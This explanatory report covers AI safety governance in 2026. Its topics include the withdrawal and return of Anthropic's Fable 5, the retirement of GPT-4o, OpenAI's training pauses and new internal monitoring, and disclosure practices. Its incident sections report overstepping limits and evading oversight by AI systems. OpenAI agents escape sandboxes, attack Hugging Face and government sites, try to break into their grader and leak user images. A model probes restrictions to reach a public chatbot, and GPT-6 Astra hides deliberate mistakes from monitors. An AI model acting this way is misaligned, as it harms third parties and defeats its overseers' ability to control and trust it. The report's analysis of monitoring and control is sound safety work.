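The government could still bring back the controls after the agreement. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to do so if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick also presented the outcome as an official approval, saying the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

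A tighter classifier, the lightest remedy in the table, was enough to bring back Fable 5, which had been subject to the heaviest. The classifier took time to train and test, and it was hard to decide what to do until it was ready. Anthropic wanted to keep the model running, while the government wanted it withdrawn. They might have compromised by, for example, sending all coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks. Programmers would still have lost a lot, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

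### When users want the old model back

A withdrawal can also upset people when it has nothing to do with safety. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to GPT-4o and its eagerness to please, and that they protested. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and brought the model back for paying customers.

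Some objections were practical. OpenAI (2026) says that a group of subscribers told it they needed more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas to another model. Replacing a model may disrupt the work of someone who has spent months learning what it does well, even if the newer model scores higher on every test.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o is harder to weigh. The model's tendency to please made it comforting, and OpenAI had rolled back an extreme version of that trait four months earlier. Keeping such a model because people love it may prolong an unhealthy dependence, but removing it overnight may hurt the people who depend on it most. Giving them time to adjust is a sensible compromise, as long as the model isn't dangerous.

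OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with 15 days' notice, after giving users no usable notice the previous August. By early 2026, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. This share somewhat understates demand, because people on free accounts could not choose it. It may also represent many people, since 0.1% of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 500,000.

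Businesses usually get more time to switch models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says GPT-4o remained available through the API, so companies that had built software on it didn't have to change anything immediately. Companies and universities with their own ChatGPT workspaces can also turn on some older models for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Anthropic's earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2 gives customers at least a year with the model.

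Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could then bring a model back if retiring it turned out to be a mistake, or let researchers study it later. But the promise doesn't entitle users to access a retired model, and a long notice period before retirement is more useful to customers whose software depends on the model.

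### When it is safe to correct mistakes later

The harm a fault does before the developer corrects it depends on how fast it causes harm and how long it lasts:

harm before correction = harm per day × (days to notice + days to fix)

Suppose a fault harms 200 people a day. If the developer notices it in two days and fixes it in two more, it harms 800 people. If nobody notices it for 100 days, it harms 20,400, even with the same two-day fix. A staged release reduces the number of people harmed each day, but the developer may take longer to notice the fault.

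Correcting mistakes after release can replace some caution beforehand, but only if the harm is visible, small and reversible, and the developer still controls the model. An irritating tone or clumsy formatting meets these conditions. The developer can release the update, read the complaints and change it back.

The GPT-4o update only partly met the conditions for relying on correction after release. The flattery was obvious enough for people to notice within days, and OpenAI could return to the old version. But for a user in a mental health crisis, the harm might have been serious and irreversible. OpenAI now treats such flattery as a reason to block a launch, which suggests that it no longer thinks a quick rollback is enough.

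Help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons fails most of the conditions, even when the developer hosts the model, so most of the protection has to be in place before release. A successful attacker will try to hide, and the damage may be permanent. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the directive, which is less time than GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into AISI's simulated network. A developer that noticed such an attack early could stop it, but one that found it in stored traffic a week later could only help to clean up.

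If a model's weights are public, its developer can never fully correct a fault, because an attacker who benefits from the fault can keep the old copy.

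## Slowing or pausing development inside the company

Classifiers, vetting and staged access control who can use a model and how, but they do little about harm the model causes before it has customers. By the summer of 2026, developers were training and testing models by having them run programs, search for information and attack practice targets. They sometimes ran thousands of copies at once, and some of those copies reached real systems.

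After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tested the safeguards it already used on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. But the models were running in a research environment that was less well guarded than those products, because OpenAI did not monitor every job there that used tools. Postponing a launch would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test.

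### Incidents during testing and internal use

The July incident began in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet for testing models safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped and that hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the swarm on 20 July and moved to shut it down.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes them as acting like a devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves so the group could succeed. They also tried to break into the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks an equally misaligned and more capable group could have caused a catastrophe.

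OpenAI then searched its records and found dozens more cases of unauthorised activity. Kahn reports that some of these cases affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in others the agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

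Anthropic's three July disclosures came from a similar search. The company reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, and two of the affected organisations learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. Even at that low rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect a few intrusions, and a victim may never notice.

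On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Amodei had written in September that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

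### OpenAI's first pause

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped all of its frontier models' jobs in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

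Each of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 was partial.

| Pause | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks from late July | RL training on the latest models meant for release | Public products, and research jobs that met the new controls |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 11 days to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the API |

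OpenAI had a good reason to continue some of this work. It wanted evidence from smaller runs about how its models behaved before it started the large one, and a complete stop would have kept it from collecting that. It moved safety and alignment jobs to the secured environments first.

But the partial pause slowed OpenAI less than the word "pause" suggests. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it mostly delayed later models. OpenAI released Astra itself on 3 September, six days after restarting the run. At the start of that month, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

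OpenAI said it would restart the large run after assessing the models' behaviour in smaller runs, validating its safeguards and gathering more evidence of alignment. It did not publish a score that the models had to reach or say how many escape attempts the sandboxes had to withstand. When the run restarted, outsiders learned that the company had met its new requirements, but they could not check this.

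### What the new monitoring costs

The most expensive lasting change was probably the monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity for every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the monitoring system alerts staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

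OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, a company could then do only about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) as much of this work, so a job that took ten days would take 12. The figure varies between jobs and excludes the computing that updates a model's weights during training, so the research programme as a whole slows by less.

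Unlike a two-week pause, this burden continues for as long as the monitoring does. But monitoring also gives the company a chance to stop the next incident while it is still small, which a pause cannot do. To test this, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

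The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after studying that same incident. A new kind of escape would be a better test, and one occurred within weeks.

### The September escape

On 20 September, a model in training was working on a search task that it was supposed to complete without internet access. When its searches failed, it probed the restrictions, found a gap and reached a public chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the model sent the chatbot a simple test question and then 18 requests for help with its task.

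OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic switch that should have stopped the run failed, and staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. This was slow by OpenAI's own rule for serious alerts, which required a pause if staff were still in doubt after 30 minutes.

OpenAI has since made stopping faster. By November, it could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This does not make people quicker to give the order, and a quicker decision would matter more if staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do.

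This time OpenAI paused much more, including all training of its most capable models, and published its conditions for resuming. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then attack its own systems again to look for others. For these attacks, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the sandboxes. They succeeded, using unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and resumed on 1 October.

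The exercise found real weaknesses that OpenAI had missed in August, when it also attacked its own research environments. The exercise did not prove that the sandboxes were secure. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A persistent swarm of agents may still be able to exploit a more difficult route.

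OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run in which the model escaped. It planned a new run with more alignment training, because the model had tried to escape even though its training already penalised such behaviour. A developer can contain such a model with stronger security and still not know why the penalty failed.

### From denial to delay at Anthropic

In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 1 September, it disclosed that it had paused some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the July disclosures, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused some training.

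It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default (Fortune, 2026). Less than two weeks after that disclosure, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons. One is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which in turn help build better ones. He thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

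He also explains why he did not support the pause that a well-known open letter called for in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could have learned little about these dangers by studying those models for longer. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

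On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. The company wanted the time mainly to protect its weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. It set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also began checking, before adopting each significant new training method, whether the method would make models harder to monitor.

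Amodei announced two other delays besides the training delay, though some news reports mention only that one. Anthropic had put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and it had recently paused the general release of new ones, as The Straits Times also reported. The models it held back from release had not met the standards Anthropic thought more capable systems needed, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, and smaller research projects continued.

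### What a 14-day wait does

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. In February, Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from wide internal use for 24 hours. The new wait is longer but narrower, because staff can still use the model for other work.

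During the wait, researchers can go on using the previous model, so Anthropic loses less than 14 days. Suppose that research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of w days, researchers with the old model do the work that would have taken w/s days with the new one. The time lost is therefore

w − w/s = w × (1 − 1/s)

The table compares Anthropic's wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a legal requirement. The speed-ups are invented.

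| How much faster research goes with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 ten to twelve weeks apart. If each new model made research 25% faster, the 14-day wait would barely slow research, setting it back by less than three days in each cycle.

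The wait would matter much more if self-improvement became very fast. If models could build their successors in a day, there could be hundreds of generations in a year. A 14-day wait would limit that to 26, and a 90-day wait to four. These limits are far above the current pace, and Amodei presents the rule as a small first step.

A wait also gives staff time to examine a model before its work affects the next one. Two weeks is long enough to run many automated tests but too short for most outside reviews. Anthropic has not said what result would make it extend the wait.

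### Less time for safety work

METR supplied the best outside evidence that progress has sped up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate rests on internal data, and the public version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers speed up too. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

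Faster progress is a problem for safety if work on safeguards does not speed up as well. Suppose models used to take 12 months to reach the next dangerous level of ability and safeguards take nine months to prepare, which left the developer three months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, models reach that level in six months, three months before the safeguards are ready. A six-week delay would close only half of that gap.

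AI can speed up safety work too. If it also halved the nine months needed for the safeguards, they would be ready after four and a half months, and the developer would again have time to spare. Computer security provides some evidence for this. Amodei says the number of flaws Anthropic found is typical of AI-driven searches across the industry, and Claude is helping to write replacements for software the company used to get from others.

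Other safety work is harder to speed up, and adding computing power can't shorten it much. Outside reviews like METR's can come out months after the models they cover, and a laboratory trial with human participants can go only as fast as the participants do. If capability research keeps accelerating, how long a careful developer has to wait will increasingly depend on these slow steps.

### Proposals for law

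Amodei argues that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and his November essay outlines a law with five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
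3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with access like an employee's, to check whether it does what it claims.
4. **Speed limits.** A new frontier model would have to wait before it could help improve the next, at first for 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** Rules would limit how fast the most capable models advance.

Unlike most existing rules, such a law would let a regulator step in before there is a product. It would have required an assessment before the work that led to the Hugging Face attack.

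Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI soon did the same. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the commitment excellent but says neither company has given evaluators an employee's full access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that risk assessments and audits would restrain a company that wanted to satisfy the law on paper. He would still keep them, but wants to work out who judges the assessments and what happens when one is inadequate.

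On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed requiring adequate safeguards before each new capability threshold. Unlike a 60-day wait, the length of this delay would depend on evidence. That is fairer when a model turns out to be safe, because work can continue as soon as the evidence is good enough. But it requires tests that can show when a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic has found that its tests often can't. A fixed wait is crude, but anyone with access to the company's records can check whether the company observed it. A law could combine the two by setting a minimum wait for every frontier model and a longer one for any model whose safeguards are not ready.

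### Stop, slow down or carry on

Amodei rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

thezvi replies that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would notice if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. If it would be, then Amodei's real objection is that others won't join, and he should work to change that. If it wouldn't, he should defend the view that the benefits are worth the danger even when nobody is racing.

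Much of this disagreement is about whether a few months of good engineering can remove the main dangers. If those dangers come from insecure sandboxes, missing monitors and slow reactions, such work will remove many of them, and slowing down makes sense. But a few months will not be enough, however well a company uses them, if nobody knows how to make a much more capable model reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The incidents of 2026 support both views. OpenAI could have prevented the July attack with safeguards it already had, but in September a model tried to escape despite training that penalised such attempts.

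Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among those who backed Amodei's September proposal to slow down, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking governments and companies to pace development together, eWeek reports in *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. In the same article, Nick Moës, who runs the policy organisation The Future Society, says a pause has to cover the whole industry because OpenAI could be "replaced by Anthropic" if it slowed down alone.

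President Donald Trump opposed the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook" and that the state newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold China back. They had some reason to think so, because Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while the United States slows down.

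The argument for continuing development is strongest if even a short delay would give up the lead. Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. If every US developer lost six weeks and Chinese developers lost none, the US would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. It would still be ahead after one such delay, but several in a year could erase the lead. A company that paused alone for six weeks would give up a larger share of its lead, since the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

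This argument leaves out that carrying on also has a risk, which is that a developer could lose control of its own models and then gain nothing from being ahead. OpenAI's pauses were also partly for repairs it would have had to make anyway. An unplanned stop after a serious attack, perhaps on a government's orders, could easily last longer than 11 days.

### What would show that a pause achieved something

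A company can describe almost any gap in its schedule as a pause. Outsiders can judge a pause better if the company says beforehand what must be true for work to resume. By this measure, OpenAI's September pause was the best of the year, because the company named two conditions while the work was still stopped. But one of them was to carry out more attacks on its own systems, which OpenAI could meet regardless of the results. A stronger condition would have required a specific result, such as no undetected escape in a given number of attempts by a team that had not built the defences.

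Anthropic's condition for January is looser. The company will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress, and Anthropic itself decides what would satisfy it. The embedded evaluators could help by publishing, before pre-training starts, their view of whether the new model's safeguards are ready.

Lists of completed work are more informative than promises, though they can mislead. A count of 18,000 fixed security issues doesn't show how serious they were or how many remain. If 50 of them each gave a thief a way to reach the model's weights, fixing only 45 of those would leave fewer ways in than fixing the other 17,950. It would be more useful to know whether skilled attackers who could steal a test file from Anthropic's most protected systems in November can still do so in January.

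The pause may matter less than what people do during it. Anthropic could have hired more security staff without a delay, but engineers who can train large models are scarce, and delaying pre-training frees some of them to work on alignment and monitoring. The six-week delay would have achieved little if they had stayed on their old projects.

Better results are the most convincing evidence, and OpenAI has some. In July, its agents were loose for more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. In September, staff stopped the escaped model in under three hours. The comparison is rough, because one model asking a chatbot for help is easier to deal with than a swarm of agents. The September escape also shows that the first pause had left a hole in the sandbox unfixed. Still, the monitoring that OpenAI extended after July caught a kind of escape it was not designed to catch.

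The evidence that the pauses made the models themselves better behaved is weaker. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's tests of whether models respect restrictions, but they are different models, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects. To isolate the effect of a pause, OpenAI would have to compare the same model before and after the extra alignment training, using tests that had not informed the design of that training.

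Outside checks can also find what a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

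## What companies tell users and the public

Almost nobody outside an AI company can read its monitoring records or try its unreleased models, so most people know only what the company chooses to tell them. Companies share this information through several channels, which reach different people at different times.

| Channel | Main readers | What it contains | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in the product | The user | Whether a safeguard blocked the request or sent it to another model | At once |
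| Release notes and API messages | Software developers | Changes in behaviour and reasons for refusals | With the change, if the company announces it |
| System card | Specialists | One model's tests, risks and safeguards | Usually on launch day |
| Risk report | The public and outside reviewers | The overall risk from all the company's models | Every three to six months at Anthropic |
| Incident disclosure | Victims, then the public | What went wrong and what the company changed | After the company notices and investigates |

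Of these, only a notice reaches people while they can still rephrase a request or try another tool. Anthropic's API gives the reason for a refusal to the developer, so people using that developer's app learn only what the developer passes on. Missing release notes cause a different problem, because a developer whose program suddenly starts failing needs to know whether the model has changed. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls that developers complained earlier in the year about quiet changes to Claude Code that they said made it worse.

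A system card covers one new model, and Anthropic doesn't write a new risk report for every release, so a card can leave an important question for later. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company admitted that a determined and well-funded state could have a "significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biology abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It didn't think states were prioritizing such attempts. It promised to discuss the remaining risk in a forthcoming risk report, and the next one came out on 14 August, more than nine weeks after Fable 5's public release.

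These documents also rely on labels that are hard to interpret. Until 25 June, the card's executive summary gave the risk from misalignment as "low", while the body gave it as "very low". In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" to reflect its uncertainty, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Without a range of probabilities for each label, readers can't tell how much "low" differs from "very low".

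### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards limited help with building rival frontier models, including work such as designing AI chips and setting up pre-training. Users could see when the cybersecurity and biology safeguards had switched them to an older model, but they saw no notice when the limit on frontier model work made Fable 5's answers less effective.

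Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage from the system card, which listed three methods Anthropic could use: changing the user's prompt before the model read it, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or retraining a small number of its parameters.

Anthropic gave two reasons in the card for restricting this work. It feared speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. It also wanted to stop the people most willing to break its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to build competing models. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports a third reason that the company gave Fortune. It didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode the lead of the United States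 and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them.

The original card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the share of traffic affected at about 0.03%, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those few organisations could have been heavily affected. If they each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1) would have received a weakened answer. The true share was probably lower, since organisations that build AI tend to use it heavily.

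Researchers found the passage within hours and were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access this way and wrote in Interconnects that he could no longer trust the best model in the world for his own work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

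Some of these complaints were about the restriction itself and others about hiding it. In the LessWrong copy of *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic had legitimate, even if partly competitive, reasons not to help rivals build frontier models, but calls the original policy a serious mistake.

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the restriction. It announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologised, and a spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The restriction itself remained, so Howard's objection still applies.

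The company updated the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in the card's changelog. But it replaced the original passage, so anyone who wants to know exactly what customers could read on the first day has to rely on quotations that critics saved. Keeping the old version next to the new one would have been better.

Critics knew about the hidden safeguard only because Anthropic disclosed it, but the disclosure was in a 319-page document, and Lambert noted that the launch announcement explained only the visible safeguards. Even a user who had read the whole document would have known only that Anthropic was weakening some answers, not which ones.

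### Why a company might hide a safeguard

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard in Fable 5. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower. Anthropic hid this one so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

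If a company notifies users of every block, they can quickly find the limit of what it allows. Suppose someone has 1,000 versions of a forbidden request, ordered from vague to explicit, and wants the most explicit one that gets through. They can try the middle version, discard half the list depending on the result, and repeat. They will find the limit in about ten attempts, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

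If the safeguard is hidden, they have to measure answer quality instead. If the model solves a test problem 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time when weakened, telling these rates apart fairly reliably takes about 80 runs in each condition. The same search would then need roughly 900 runs instead of ten.

That would deter a student, but a rival AI company could easily afford it. Hiding the safeguard therefore gave the least protection against the organisations most able to build a dangerous model.

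Hiding the safeguard would also have made its mistakes harder to find, since people can't report false alarms they don't see. And it gave every user reason to be suspicious, including those whose requests were never affected. A researcher who got a poor answer about AI couldn't know whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it, and anyone testing Fable 5's research skills might have published a wrong result.

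Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might lead to more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. A visible safeguard is still better, because users who are wrongly blocked at least know to go elsewhere.

### OpenAI's bad news about Astra

OpenAI was more open when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. On launch day, it published a short safety overview listing the seven points it considered most important. The fifth was that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

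OpenAI added that Astra was less likely to include anything incriminating in its written reasoning. It also said that most of the evidence for this came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text. A reader with no technical background could learn all this in a few minutes.

But the overview doesn't convey how large the problem was. It leaves out how rarely a monitor caught Astra's deliberate mistakes when the model tried to hide them. It also presents Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope, without mentioning AISI's finding that the model sometimes attacked simulated outsiders. Both results were only in the full system card. A short summary needs to include the best evidence against its main claims, because many people will read only the summary.

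### Anthropic's August risk report

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, the company admitted that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. According to The Next Web, the gap left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Publishing this was embarrassing, and the company deserves credit for it.

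Anthropic was less forthcoming about how much AI was speeding up its own research. It wrote in the public version that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in it that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

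METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it was misleading. Doubling the pace of AI progress is one of the conditions for crossing the company's threshold for automated research, so readers would take "not yet" as a clear answer. The estimate of 1.97 was only 1.5% below two, and nobody could measure the speed-up that precisely. METR's later estimate for October was also about two, but METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three. Anthropic could have fixed the problem by publishing how uncertain it was, which wouldn't have helped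 rivals go faster.

### The evidence METR couldn't publish

Anthropic's redactions to METR's own work are harder to judge. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared training data, internal surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview about 15 key staff. In return, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the key evidence from the roughly 100-page report, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

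METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on evidence it had to leave out. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This shows readers where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about that evidence "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought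 the report was worth having even with them.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for the causes of the speed-up. It doesn't justify understating the size of the speed-up, as the August report did.

METR's earlier work with Anthropic involved smaller gaps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February risk report, mentions five redacted passages that METR could read. Anthropic later gave METR a private supplement with more evidence. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. An outside review can improve what the public reads even when some of the evidence stays private.

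### Comparing companies

A fair comparison needs the same questions and the same rules for every company. METR tried this between 16 February and 16 March 2026 in a pilot that assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, none of the companies removed information important to its conclusions. Anthropic removed much more from the November assessment, although its questions also covered more commercially sensitive matters.

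How quickly a company publishes matters as well. The gaps at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 ranged from nothing to several months.

| Event | Date | Public account | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers its agents' attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | 1 day |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 9 June | System card, 9 June | None |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Overview and system card, 3 September | None |
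| Anthropic's first statement on the Fable 5 suspension leaves out the demonstration attack code | 12 June | Anthropic's fuller account, 30 June | 18 days |
| Date of the models in METR's review of the August risk report | 15 July | METR's review, 5 November | 16 weeks |

Even a system card published on launch day comes too late for outsiders to influence the launch. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by the time METR's review came out, and Fable 5.2 followed four days later.

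Companies also choose what to measure, which makes it hard to compare the numbers they publish. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index that Anthropic created to track how much of its research AI does. By August, Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, with people overseeing it, in 26% of the work measured, up from less than 1% in February. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated about a twofold improvement in the models themselves.

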